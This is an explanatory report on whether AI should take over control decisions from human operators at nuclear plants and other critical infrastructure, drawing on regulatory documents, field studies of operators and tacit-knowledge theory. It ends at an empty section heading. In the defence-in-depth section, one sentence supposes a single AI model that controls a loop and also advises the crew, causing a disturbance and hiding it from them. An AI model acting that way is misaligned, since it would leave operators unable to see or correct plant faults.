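# AI and human judgement in the control of nuclear plants and other critical infrastructure

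## How is a hazardous plant controlled today, and what would delegating control to AI mean?

Losing control of a nuclear power station, electricity grid or chemical works can kill people or cut off a service that millions depend on. Human operators and automatic equipment run these plants together. The operators work in a control room or beside the machinery, and are employed by the utility or other company that owns the plant. The automatic equipment has handled much of the moment-to-moment work for decades, nearly always by applying rules that engineers wrote in advance. Developers now offer these plants artificial intelligence (AI) that learns its behaviour from data. It is mostly used to diagnose faults and advise operators, though in a few experiments it controls equipment directly.

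Many operators and engineers doubt that AI systems can take over the human share of the work. They argue that it depends on tacit knowledge, which is what a skilled person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words or rules. Supporters of delegation reply that people also make mistakes, some of them disastrous. To weigh the two positions, we need to know who or what makes the decisions in a plant today. This is easiest to see in a reactor, because nuclear regulators have set down the division of labour in great detail.

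### The automatic loops

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, water flows through the core at more than 500°F (260°C), under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. It carries the heat to steam generators, where it passes through U-shaped tubes and boils a separate body of water outside them. The steam drives the turbine. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, teaches its staff the design from its *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*. The manual lists the main ways to change the reactor's power: moving the control rods, which absorb neutrons; changing the amount of boric acid, another absorber, in the coolant; and changing the flow of steam.

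In normal running nobody moves the rods to follow demand. Operators select an electrical load and a rate of change at the turbine, and the reactor follows. The link between the two is the heat that crosses the steam generator:

Q = U × A × (T_avg − T_steam)

Q is the rate of heat transfer, T_avg is the average temperature of the reactor coolant, and T_steam is the temperature of the steam. U and A are properties of the tubes and hardly change. When the turbine valves open wider, steam pressure and temperature fall, more heat crosses the tubes, and the coolant returns to the reactor at a lower temperature. The rod control system withdraws rods when T_avg drops below its programmed value, and continues until the temperature recovers.

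Even the programmed value of T_avg, the average coolant temperature, is a compromise. If T_avg stayed constant, steam pressure would fall from about 1,090 pounds per square inch at zero power to 750 at full power, too low for the turbine. If steam pressure stayed constant, the coolant leaving the reactor would reach about 630°F, uncomfortably close to boiling. Most Westinghouse plants therefore let T_avg rise with load, usually by 30°F.

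Another loop, described in Gibson's *Intro. to PWR Systems* (1993), sets the flow of make-up water according to the level in the pressuriser, the heated vessel that keeps the coolant under pressure. Between 15% and 100% of rated power, the automatic systems can follow a load change of 5% a minute, or a sudden step of 10%, without shutting the reactor down. According to the Idaho National Laboratory report *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, when a plant abruptly loses its electrical load, rod control, pressuriser pressure control and the steam dump (valves that send surplus steam straight to the condenser) must all work, and only certain plants can withstand a full loss.

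All of this is closed-loop control, in which a machine measures the plant, decides and acts without a person approving each action. People still make some slower adjustments, such as diluting the boric acid to add power without moving rods.

### The protection system

Because the regulating loops can fail, a separate protection system monitors the plant for dangerous conditions. The chapter on protection in the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* gives the example of high coolant pressure. Four channels measure the pressure, each with its own power supply and cable route. In each channel, a circuit compares the reading with a fixed limit of 2,385 pounds per square inch. When two of the four readings exceed the limit, the logic cuts power to the coils that hold the reactor trip breakers closed. The breakers open, the rod drives lose power, and the rods fall into the core within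 a few seconds.

Under the two-out-of-four rule, one faulty sensor can neither block a shutdown nor cause one. If the protection system loses electrical power, which is its most likely failure, it goes into a safe or acceptable state. It also starts emergency equipment, such as the pumps that inject borated water after a pipe breaks.

Designers keep protection systems separate from control systems. Control loops may use measurements from the protection channels, but only through isolation amplifiers, which stop an electrical fault on the control side from reaching those channels. A shared defect could still disable identical channels at the same time, and this is the greatest concern with programmable digital systems. Plant owners often address it by adding a diverse actuation system, a backup built differently, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has described.

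### Operators and the first half hour

After a trip stops the chain reaction, the fuel keeps giving off decay heat, which must be removed for days. In an accident, operators are needed mainly during this period, and designers try not to rely on them in the first few minutes. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that safety systems should start automatically for fast-acting faults, and that safety should not depend on human action for about the first 30 minutes.

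The half hour is a design rule based on the premise that people are most likely to err just after an event begins, when many alarms sound and nobody yet understands the situation. ONR acknowledges that it does not come from measurements of how long operators need. The rule affects the size of equipment, since a cooling tank, for example, must hold enough water to last the half hour. The plant owner must also show that the operators can finish in time. Engineering models give the latest moment at which the safety system can start and still succeed. Task analysis, simulation or observation gives the time a crew takes to notice the fault, diagnose it, plan and act. That time must fit inside the limit with a margin for uncertainty.

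Operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to restore one that has failed. But the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly to a live signal.

Operators out in the plant are allowed longer. IAEA guidance quoted by ONR suggests 60 minutes for their actions, because someone in the control room must first understand the fault and contact a colleague, who then has to travel and do the work. ONR accepts shorter times for actions that need little thought. For example, a crane driver whose only correct response to an alarm is to stop the crane does not need half an hour. In the United States, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), an American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard, also set minimum times before a designer could rely on an operator's action.

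Operators work from written procedures for almost everything, including the periodic tests of safety equipment that take up much of a shift. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which melted part of a reactor core, the industry adopted symptom-based emergency procedures. These start from what the instruments show, so a crew can protect the core before identifying the fault.

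Some emergency tasks can be given either to operators or to automatic controls. After a large pipe break, for example, pumps inject water from a storage tank, and before the tank runs dry they must switch to drawing water from the floor of the containment building. In some older designs, operators made that switch by hand. The NRC's *Item B-17*, a review of whether to automate such actions, assumed in 1982 that operators took 10% of emergency actions in the short term and 50% in the long term. It put the failure rate of automatic controls at about 1 in 10,000 demands, compared with 1 in 100 for practised operators under early stress and 1 in 1,000 later on. These figures were assumptions, and the NRC called the uncertainties in its analysis very large, so they are poor evidence of how crews perform. The agency closed the issue in 2000 with no new requirements because it judged that better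 training, plant-specific simulators and symptom-based procedures had dealt with the concern.

*Automating execution of surveillance procedures for NPP main control rooms* (2024), a paper on automating routine tests in nuclear power plants (NPPs), points out that nobody can write a procedure for every context in such a complex system. When no procedure applies, operators rely on their own understanding of the plant and are more likely to make errors. They are therefore least reliable in the part of the job for which people most often claim tacit knowledge.

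### Defence in depth

These layers are part of a wider scheme that engineers call defence in depth, which uses several independent layers of protection so that no single failure causes an accident. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out five levels.

- Level 1 is conservative design and high quality in construction and operation, to prevent abnormal conditions from arising.
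- Level 2 consists of control, limiting and protection systems that detect failures and bring the plant back.
- Level 3 relies on engineered safety features and accident procedures to control the accidents that designers planned for.
- Level 4 is accident management, for severe conditions beyond that plan.
- Level 5 is the emergency response outside the site after a significant release of radioactive material.

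Defence in depth includes people at every level. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) counts procedures and operator actions as safety provisions in the same way as equipment. The scheme depends on the levels being independent, so designers pay special attention to fires, floods and earthquakes that could breach several at once. AI could also make levels fail together, in a way that is harder to see. If one model both controlled a regulating loop and advised the crew about disturbances in that loop, a single error in the model could cause a disturbance and hide it from the crew.

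### Grids and chemical plants

A grid control room also divides its work by speed. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, governors on the generators respond to changes in frequency within seconds, and a central computer sends power stations new targets every few seconds. Over minutes and hours, operators reschedule generation, switch lines and, as a last resort, order customers to be disconnected. A grid has no real equivalent of the reactor trip, because switching everything off would cause the blackout that operators are trying to prevent.

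Chemical plants resemble reactors more closely. Regulating loops hold temperatures, flows and levels steady, and a separate safety system closes valves or stops feeds at fixed limits. Control-room operators direct colleagues outside. The human response can be simpler, though. ONR notes that protecting staff at chemical plants on nuclear sites may often mean making the process safe and evacuating, which can take less than half an hour.

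### Fixed logic and learned AI

The automatic systems described so far follow fixed logic. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023, defines automation as a system that performs a specific task by following rules set in advance, and gives reactor protection as an example. In what the plan calls an autonomous system, training an algorithm on data determines both what the system does and when it acts.

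An engineer can look up the pressure trip's limit of 2,385, ask why it is not 2,400, and test the circuit above and below it. A neural network trained to do the same job might contain millions of fitted numbers, none of which is the limit. Engineers would have to run the network to find out where it acts, and they could test only the conditions they thought to try.

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), from the Halden research project in Norway, argues that engineers can to some extent validate that machine-learning algorithms give the same output for the same input, and so treat them much like ordinary software. This consistency helps with testing, but it does not establish that the output is right for a plant state that nobody tested.

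Three kinds of AI matter here. Diagnostic models estimate the condition of equipment from its measurements, for example to tell a drifting instrument from a real change in the plant. Halden researchers began work on "neuro-fuzzy" systems for checking signals in the 1990s. Reinforcement-learning controllers learn to choose actions by trial and reward, usually in a simulator. Language-model assistants can search event reports or find a procedure, and developers also propose using them to filter alarms and suggest diagnoses.

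Bye is much warier of language models than of the other machine learning he discusses, because they can produce fluent but false statements. He says that 94% accuracy may be enough for some applications, but nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. He also warns that a tool's role can change even if its software doesn't. A program that helps engineers search old incident reports raises few regulatory concerns, but it becomes part of the control loop once it gives live advice to the control room.

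### The NRC's levels of autonomy

The NRC plan grades uses of AI by how much they leave to people. Level 0 means no AI. The plan describes Levels 1 to 4 only in general terms, so the plant examples here are illustrations.

| Level | Who decides | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Insight | A person, with machine assistance that does not affect plant safety, security or control | A model predicts when a pump will need new bearings, and engineers schedule the repair |
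| 2. Collaboration | An algorithm recommends; a person vets the recommendation and carries it out | A model identifies a probable leak in one steam generator, and the crew checks the evidence before isolating it |
| 3. Operation | An algorithm decides and acts under human oversight | A learned controller adjusts feedwater flow while an operator watches and can take over |
| 4. Fully autonomous | An algorithm operates, controls and adapts without human intervention or oversight | A small reactor at a remote site changes power and handles faults with no crew |

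The NRC expects that higher levels may need closer regulatory scrutiny. Bye thinks that Level 4 might be acceptable for a nuclear battery in a satellite or a plant on the moon, where the worst accident would harm few people, but that ordinary industrial plants will probably still require human oversight. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* web page explains that, under an executive order of September 29, 2026, the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, and that the new term refers to the same technologies.

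The levels measure only how much authority a plant gives to AI, excluding any it has already given to other machines. A reactor protection system acts without human approval, but it is at Level 0 because it contains no AI.

### Which decisions are in dispute

Automatic protection systems already shut reactors down without waiting for an operator, faster than any crew could, and nobody in this debate argues for running a plant by hand. These systems are not the most likely place for AI to be introduced, since the nuclear industry has been sceptical of using even conventional digital equipment in them, and Bye judges that the field is not ready for AI-based methods.

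The decisions that people still make are slower and take more interpretation. Operators decide whether an odd reading means a bad sensor or a real leak, which procedure applies, when to send someone to look, and what to do when no procedure fits. A learned system could inform those decisions, recommend an answer, or make them itself. The sharpest change is from Level 2 to Level 3, when a person stops approving each action. Those who oppose that step because of tacit knowledge have to show that these decisions draw on knowledge missing from plant data and procedures, and that operators apply it dependably under pressure. To justify the step, its supporters have to show that a learned system would do at least as well in conditions that nobody rehearsed.

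## What do experienced operators know that procedures and instruments do not record?

No set of records describes a plant completely. Owners replace pumps, reroute pipes and change settings over the decades, and they do not always update the drawings. The people who work there learn the differences. They also learn things like which gauge reads low, how long a sluggish valve takes to close and what the turbine hall normally sounds like.

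Those who want operators to keep control argue that experienced operators' knowledge fills gaps in the drawings, procedures and stored instrument readings. The gaps matter most in unusual conditions, when mistakes also do the most harm. An AI system that learned from the records would have the same gaps, and nothing in the records would reveal where they were. The argument requires only that operators know something relevant that the machine does not, even if the machine is faster and more careful.

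### Kinds of tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowing in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people, for example, can pick out a friend's face among thousands but cannot explain how they do it. Polanyi also held that all knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, even knowledge we can write out in full. On this view, an operator following even a perfect procedure needs skill that isn't written down, such as judging whether a pressure that fluctuates slightly counts as stable.

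The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorts tacit knowledge by the reason it stays tacit. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but have not, perhaps because nobody asked or they assumed everyone knew. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body and brain. For example, a cyclist cannot say how she balances, though scientists could in principle work it out. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the sense of what sounds right in a language, and Collins sees no way to make it explicit.

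Knowledge can be hard to pass on even when people could put it into words. Collins studied Western laboratories that struggled to reproduce a Moscow team's measurements on sapphire. The laboratories came to trust the results only after their scientists had made the measurements with scientists from Moscow.

A plant owner can collect relational knowledge by asking the right questions. Collecting bodily knowledge requires new sensors or patient study, and a group's knowledge may last only as long as its members keep working together.

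### The undocumented backfeed

T&D World, an electricity trade magazine, describes an outage caused by a storm at an unnamed cooperative in the American Midwest. The trouble was on a feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to local customers. Alarms and device reports reached the control room from several systems, but the staff could not tell what was happening. Over the years the cooperative had modified the feeder without fully updating its official model of the network.

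Power could backfeed the feeder (reach it from the other direction) through a normally open tie, a switch between two lines that usually stays open. The model, equipment maps, switching procedures and live display all omitted this path, and only one veteran operator knew about it. According to T&D World, the gap lengthened the outage and increased the safety risk.

An operator who opens the switch nearest the substation expects the line beyond it to be dead. If such a path connects the line to a second source, the line may still be live, and a repair crew that trusts the screen could touch it. An operator who knows about the path can isolate both ends, or use the path to supply some customers from the other side during the repair.

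The article does not name the cooperative or the operator, and it goes on to recommend software that stores veterans' knowledge, so it is poor evidence of how often this happens. It gives a clear example, but of relational knowledge. The veteran could have described the path in a sentence, and someone could then have corrected the map. Until then, the map would have misled an AI system just as it misled the other operators.

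The cooperative did not know what to ask, which is the harder problem. A retiring operator can answer every question and still not mention a switch she has taken for granted for 20 years. T&D World reports that veterans also know which devices misreport and how the grid behaves under stress. It reports that newer operators rely more on the official model, so gaps in the data make them more cautious and more likely to refer decisions to their superiors.

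### How operators watch a running plant

Field studies in nuclear control rooms offer better evidence. In *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant* (2000), Mumaw, Roth and colleagues studied operators at two plants during normal running. They found that readings changed and indications appeared all the time, and that the difficulty was to pick out the few that mattered and follow them up. This makes the job unlike guard duty, which has long quiet periods and only an occasional faint sign of trouble.

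Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design*, a summary of the same research, describes monitoring as closer to solving problems than to keeping watch. Both plants studied were in Canada. One had an older control room with almost entirely analogue instruments, and the other had somewhat more computer-based equipment.

An NRC report on cognitive task analysis, the study of the thinking that a job requires, explains where the noise comes from. A nuclear plant has thousands of components. Each is highly reliable, but at any moment many are out of service or faulty, and operators have to interpret every reading with those in mind. Displays often show a value without the normal or recent values that would give it meaning, and they may not show the actual state of a component under automatic control.

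Operators at both Canadian plants had invented ways to cope. They cut out meaningless changes, made important readings stand out and created information that the designers had not provided. Roth calls this "finishing the design". For instance, an operator filling a tank might set a temporary alarm just below the target level.

Operators still needed these techniques in a newer control room. Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, observed 11 operators in a computer-based control room for about 88 hours in total. The operators used many of the same strategies but carried them out through different actions. A companion paper, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, adds that they managed their workload to stay within their limits, and suggests that computer-based rooms require operators to know more about the interface.

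These studies show that monitoring takes skill that the designers did not foresee and that nobody had written down. It can be written down, since the researchers did so after watching and interviewing the operators. Field observation cannot show how many faults the operators' techniques catch or miss, because researchers do not deliberately introduce faults into a running reactor.

### A skill that researchers put into words

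The NRC report also describes a close study of one difficult skill. During start-up, operators at some plants controlled the flow of feedwater to the steam generators by hand. The written procedure listed simple steps, such as starting a pump or slowly closing a valve. Yet the water level often went past its limit and tripped the plant, and each trip delayed the start-up at great cost.

Roth and Woods observed and interviewed experienced operators in 1988 to find out why. The level in a steam generator can move the wrong way at first. Cold feedwater collapses some of the steam bubbles in the water, so the level may fall just after an operator adds water. When steam flow rises, the pressure drops and the bubbles expand, so the level rises even though the generator is losing water. Engineers call these effects shrink and swell. At low power, the operators also lacked accurate measurements of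 steam flow and feedwater flow.

The feedwater operator could not control the water level alone. The reactor operator and the turbine operator also affected it, so the feedwater operator had to know what each was about to do. Experienced crews had learned to keep the swings small by timing their actions and talking to each other in ways the procedure did not describe.

The case supports the operators' argument because the procedure listed the actions but left out the skill. But the researchers made that skill explicit, and their findings went into training and new displays and contributed to moves towards automatic feedwater control. The frequent trips also show that even hard-won human skill can fall short of what a task needs.

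### What the body knows

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) includes a study of pulp and paper mills where computers were replacing older controls. Workers who had judged the process on the mill floor by the feel, smell, sound and look of the material now sat in control rooms and watched screens. Zuboff called their earlier ability action-centred skill, because they learned and used it through physical contact with the work. The screens required intellective skill, her term for the ability to reason about a process from symbols.

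Many workers felt that they had lost touch with the process, and some did not trust the numbers. But Zuboff also stressed that the computers produced information about the process that nobody on the floor had had before, so the move added one source of knowledge while removing another.

Nuclear control-room operators have always relied on instruments to observe the reactor, but field operators work more like the old mill workers. According to *Recommendations for Developing Nuclear Power Plant Field Operators' Visual Inspection Rounds* (2025), they tour the plant daily to look for deviations in readings or in the state of the plant. They can notice a damp patch, a hot smell or a new vibration where the plant has no sensor, which a computer that depends on the plant's instruments would miss. A plant owner could detect some of these signs by adding cameras, microphones and vibration sensors,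 without first finding out how a person recognises a bad bearing.

Control-room operators can also recognize that something needs checking but struggle to explain how they knew. Woods and Hollnagel describe observers watching crews handle faults in a full training simulator the year after the Three Mile Island accident. One operator kept moving to the reactor displays when something there needed checking, and the observers could not see what prompted him. When asked, the operators gave only vague, general answers. Of the cases here, this is the closest to Polanyi's idea of knowing more than one can tell. But it is weaker evidence of such knowledge than it seems, because a more specific question or a closer look at the room might have identified the cue.

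### Emergencies that the procedures did not fit

Emergencies are a harder test of the operators' argument, because crews must then follow detailed written procedures. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), a study for the NRC, tested whether those procedures are complete enough that a crew needs only to read and obey them.

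The researchers used training simulators at two plants whose owners had volunteered. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part, each with four or five members, and they included working shifts and crews of licensed staff. Each crew faced two emergencies, which gave 38 cases to analyse. The researchers videotaped the sessions, transcribed parts of them and looked for behaviour that the procedures did not require.

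In one emergency, high-pressure reactor coolant leaked into the residual heat removal system, a low-pressure system that cools the reactor after shutdown. In the other, the steam generators lost the feedwater that carries away the reactor's heat, and the researchers added a leaking relief valve on the pressuriser as a complication. Each plant received its own version of both events.

In six kinds of situation the crews had to think beyond the procedures:

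- A step told the crew to find and isolate a leak but not how to do it.
- The crew could not reach the relevant procedure by following the links from the one in use.
- An odd reading could come either from a fault or from actions that the crew or the automatic systems had just taken.
- A step was wrong for the circumstances.
- The sequence of procedures was leading nowhere useful, and the crew had to find another way through.
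- The crew had to weigh one safety goal against another before starting a safety system.

Most crews did well. In the coolant-leak scenarios, they used plant diagrams and alarm printouts to trace the source of the leak while continuing through the procedures. Some realised they were going round in a loop and found a procedure that let them act sooner.

In the feedwater scenario at one plant, the rules required crews to return to an earlier procedure once they had restored the water supply, and some of its steps would have cut the supply off again. The procedure's background document mentioned this possibility and left the decision to the operators' judgement. Most crews saw the problem and skipped those steps.

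The crews were less successful with the leaking relief valve. They were cooling the plant, which lowers the coolant pressure, so a leak that also lowered the pressure was easy to miss. Most crews found the leak, but two that had to decide whether to start a safety system attributed the symptoms to the cooling alone and did not start it.

At the other plant, the crews had to choose between two dangers. Starting the safety system would make up for the leaking valve but might delay the return of feedwater. The written guidance allowed them to start it if conditions "degraded". Most crews did not realise they had this choice, and few appeared to weigh the two risks. Most let conditions worsen to a limit that came with clearer instructions.

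In every scenario, at least one crew had difficulty identifying the problem and responding to it. Roth and colleagues put this at about 10% of the crews, but each scenario had only about ten crews, so the figure rests on a single crew and is very uncertain. The researchers also designed the events to be difficult, so the results do not show how often real emergencies go beyond what the procedures cover.

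The study gives good evidence that following the steps is not enough. It is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because the researchers could reconstruct much of the crews' reasoning from what they said and did. An earlier, smaller study in the same project compared crews of training instructors with a computer program, the Cognitive Environment Simulation, on two versions of the coolant leak. The program used the same evidence and followed the same line of reasoning as the instructors, so its builders had managed to write down at least that part of the diagnosis. It also detected disturbances sooner, although it did not have to work through the emergency procedures at the same time.

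It is harder to write down what one crew saw and another missed. Crews differed in how many symptoms they detected and in how hard they looked for an explanation that covered all of them. Sometimes no one member had all the evidence, so the diagnosis depended on people telling each other what they had noticed. An observer could list what each person knew, so this shared knowledge is not collective in Collins's full sense. Knowing when to interrupt a colleague and whose doubts to take seriously comes closer.

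### Who says that people must keep control?

Most people who make this argument in public do not run plants. In the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear is being deployed to support AI* (2024), Xingang Zhao, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Tennessee, says that AI should support human decisions and that the industry will not let it "take control". Yavuz Arik, a nuclear consultant, says more specifically that operators and engineers have to catch the mistake when an AI system is working from bad data, because the industry cannot trust the system to show it.

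Reuters Events' *AI finds a place in nuclear O&M*, an undated article on operations and maintenance, reports two more views. Kathryn Huff, then acting head of the US Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy, expected AI to reduce operators' mental effort in systems that do not affect safety, "but not with any control of the reactor", and added, "at least not today". Richard Vilim of Argonne National Laboratory advised developers to leave operational safety for last, because other uses offer easier economic gains. He was developing algorithms for autonomous operation himself, so his advice did not rule out AI control.

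Katya Le Blanc, who studies human factors at Idaho National Laboratory, told the Washington Examiner that using AI in plant operations would be a "natural progression", provided developers choose a method that suits the problem and the data they have.

None of these five people speaks as a licensed operator, and none of the quoted remarks relies on tacit knowledge. They give other reasons for caution, including undetected errors and the difficulty of starting with safety. These may be good reasons, but they would still apply if operators had written down everything they knew.

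Studies that do ask operators for their views have often been about something other than unrecorded knowledge. *Defining mutual awareness*, for example, reports surveys of reactor operators on the introduction of digital technology in control rooms, and is about how crew members keep track of one another's work.

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) gave maritime professionals two collision-avoidance scenarios and asked how far they trusted the automation. They neither rejected nor strongly endorsed positive statements about it. Older and more experienced participants did not report less trust than the others, which counts against the idea that doubts about AI come mainly from veteran staff, at least at sea. But ship's officers and reactor operators do different work under different rules, so the result cannot replace a survey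 of control rooms.

### When does an operator's intuition deserve trust?

An operator may have a strong feeling that something is wrong but be unable to explain it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied experts such as firefighters, considered when such intuitions deserve trust. Although they had expected to disagree, they concluded that intuition is a form of recognition and deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

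Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who recognised infections in premature babies before blood tests confirmed them, but at first could not say how. When researchers asked about particular cases in detail, the nurses could identify many of the signs. People who pick individual shares, by contrast, can practise for decades without becoming reliable, because the cues they use predict too little.

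Kahneman and Klein also point out that a professional may have real skill in some parts of a job and not in others. This fits plant operators well because their tasks vary so much. Kahneman and Klein did not assess plant operators, so the table shows this report's own application of their test to the tasks described above.

| Task | Are the cues regular? | What feedback do operators get? | How much trust does intuition deserve? |
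|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling feedwater by hand during start-up | Yes, although the level may first move the wrong way | It comes within minutes, but only during start-ups | Considerable, for people with enough practice |
| Monitoring normal running | Often, among many irrelevant changes | Common deviations soon show their cause, but a missed sign may never come to light | Considerable for familiar patterns, less for faint ones |
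| Noticing a failing machine on an inspection round | Often, through heat, noise or leaks | It comes only if someone reports what the repair found | Moderate, and higher where maintenance staff report back |
| Diagnosing a rare combination of faults | The physics is regular, but the combination may be new to the crew | It comes almost entirely from simulators | Low, unless the crew has practised something similar |
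| Choosing between two safety goals | Only partly | The outcome does not show what the other choice would have done | Low |

The crews in the 1994 simulator study performed roughly as this test would predict. Most traced leaks, which follow regular physics and are covered in their training. They had more trouble when they had to balance a leaking valve against the return of feedwater. The study included few crews and only two kinds of emergency, so it is at most weak evidence for the test.

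Simulator training is the main reason to rate operators' judgement more highly on rare events. In an afternoon, a crew can practise handling a fault that few crews ever see in a real plant, and learn immediately whether its response worked. But crews can practise only the faults that instructors choose to run. The simulated plant also behaves as its programmers thought the real one would, so a crew that handles a simulated accident very well could still misread a real one.

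Long experience can also teach operators the wrong lesson. An operator who reduces power whenever a certain pump sounds rough will never learn whether the pump would have failed. The plant stays safe each time, so he grows more confident that the sound signals failure, whether or not it does. The NRC's report on cognitive task analysis warns that operators may have a wrong or incomplete picture of how a system works, and may control it less well than they could. It recommends checking their accounts against an engineering model of the plant's functions.

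The veteran who knew about the backfeed path does not need this test, because she knew a fact about the network that a colleague could have confirmed by inspecting the switch. The test matters for hunches that nobody can check in time. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to these, since people can feel just as sure of a hunch when they have had no chance to learn from experience. A shift supervisor choosing between an operator's hunch and an instrument should ask how often the operator has met this condition before, and how he found out whether he had been right.

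## Can AI learn the judgement that operators cannot put into words?

An operator who cannot explain a hunch may still leave evidence of it, because the plant's computers store the instrument readings, what she did next and what happened afterwards. With enough of these records, a machine might learn to act as she does without anyone stating a rule. This is the main objection to the argument from tacit knowledge, which assumes that if nobody can say how to do something, no machine can do it.

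### Polanyi's paradox

The economist David Autor explained where that assumption comes from in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). A conventional program needs exact instructions, and programmers cannot write them for a skill that people use without knowing what rules they follow. This makes the skill hard to automate. Autor named this difficulty after Polanyi and used it to explain why computers had taken over routine clerical and production work but much less of the work that needs judgement and common sense.

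Machine learning weakens the paradox because engineers supply examples instead of rules. To detect failing pump bearings, they could collect sound recordings, label each one with what mechanics found when they opened the pump, and adjust a model until its answers matched the labels. Nobody would have to describe the sound of a bad bearing. The model might pick up differences that no operator had noticed, because the labels come from the mechanics' findings and don't depend on what operators can hear.

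Strong players of the game Go often choose a move by a feeling they cannot fully explain. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had learned from past games and from playing against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. But everything that matters in Go is on the board, the rules never change, every game has a clear winner, and a program can play millions of practice games without hurting anyone.

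Autor discussed machine learning as a way round the paradox and reported that researchers disagreed about its limits. Some expected that more data and computing power would let machines match people. Others suspected that machines would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. That would be a serious weakness in a plant, where automatic control loops already handle routine conditions.

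A machine can copy what operators did, or it can learn which actions work from their results. Copying operators well requires a record of whatever guided their decisions, while learning from results requires knowing what other actions would have led to. Plants often have neither kind of record.

### Cues that nobody recorded

Suppose that operators reduce power whenever a certain pump sounds rough, which happens on one shift in 20, and that the instruments read the same whether it sounds rough or not. A system that copies operators estimates the probability of an action *a* from the recorded readings *x*. If the sound *s* is missing from the record, the system can learn only an average over the possible sounds:

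P(a | x) = Σ P(a | x, s) × P(s | x)

Here that gives (1 × 0.05) + (0 × 0.95) = 0.05. The system learns that operators reduce power in 5% of cases under these conditions, but it cannot tell which cases. The same kind of records from a million more shifts would only make the estimate more precise. The system might also link the reductions to something irrelevant that coincided with them, such as the time of night.

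A microphone or vibration sensor would supply the missing data for future shifts, but the old records would still lack the sound. Smells are harder to record. Simulator logs would not help, because a control-room simulator does not reproduce a hot smell in the turbine hall.

Simulators can record much more about the operators themselves. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 33 licensed operators and eight other people with extensive simulator training dealt with a simulated steam generator tube rupture, where reactor coolant leaks into the steam side of the plant. The researchers recorded skin conductance and eye movements and matched them in time with the simulator's logs. They wanted to estimate how well people understood the situation, but such records could also help train a model. In the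 training exercise after Three Mile Island, eye tracking might have shown what the operator looked at just before he moved to the reactor displays, but it would not have shown what he concluded or whether he was reacting to something he had heard.

Conversation is easier to capture. An owner could record shift handovers, and a language model could transcribe them and link each remark to the equipment it concerns. Operators might speak less freely if they knew that someone was recording them.

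### Why someone closed the valve

A log may show that an operator closed a valve at 2.10 a.m. but not why. The valve might have been leaking, the test schedule might have required it, or the operator might have closed the wrong valve. A system trained to copy the logged actions would treat all three cases alike.

More detailed logs don't capture the judgement that operators cannot put into words. *InSight-R* (2025) recorded the screens, mouse movements and clicks of six graduate students on a reactor simulator, and filmed them. The recordings, about three hours in total, showed what the students did but could not directly show why. None of the students left out a step, so the data also contained no examples of that error.

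Interviews can recover some of the reasons, especially if they are held soon after the event and focus on a particular case. This worked for the neonatal nurses, but the simulator crews who were asked how they knew what to check gave only vague answers. People may also come up with a neater reason afterwards than the one they had at the time.

Language models can search old shift notes and repair orders for reasons that someone wrote down, but they can also invent reasons. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave one language model 3,577 exam questions with the correct answers, had it write explanations, and trained another model on them. An owner could have a model explain the actions recorded in old logs in the same way, but the explanations would be plausible reconstructions, and the operator might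 have acted for a different reason. Hwang and colleagues warn that any systematic bias in the first model's reasoning could pass to the second.

### Actions that nobody took

Operators who always reduce power when a pump sounds rough never learn whether it would have failed, and a system trained on their records cannot learn it either. The problem is worse when crews are consistent, because their records contain no other responses to compare. Sensors and interviews cannot show what would have happened if the operators had not reduced power.

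A simulator can estimate what a different response would have done by running the same fault again with that response. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) bases a control method on this idea. A language model proposes a corrective action, and a digital twin, a computer model of the particular plant kept up to date with its measurements, simulates the result. Another program checks the simulated result, and if the action fails the check, the language model must propose another.

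*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to faults that the plant's existing control logic does not cover. Plants still rely heavily on operators to recover from these faults. In the paper's design, every proposal must pass a check, either in simulation or against formal rules, before any equipment moves.

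These checks are only as good as the model of the plant. A digital twin based on the Midwestern cooperative's official records would have left out the backfeed path, so an unsafe repair could have passed the check. Cruder simulations provide even less information about a real plant. For example, *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) demonstrates emergency advice from language models in a simplified nuclear plant built with a video-game library. This is a reasonable way to try out a method, but it provides little experience that would carry over to a control room.

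### Too few examples from one plant

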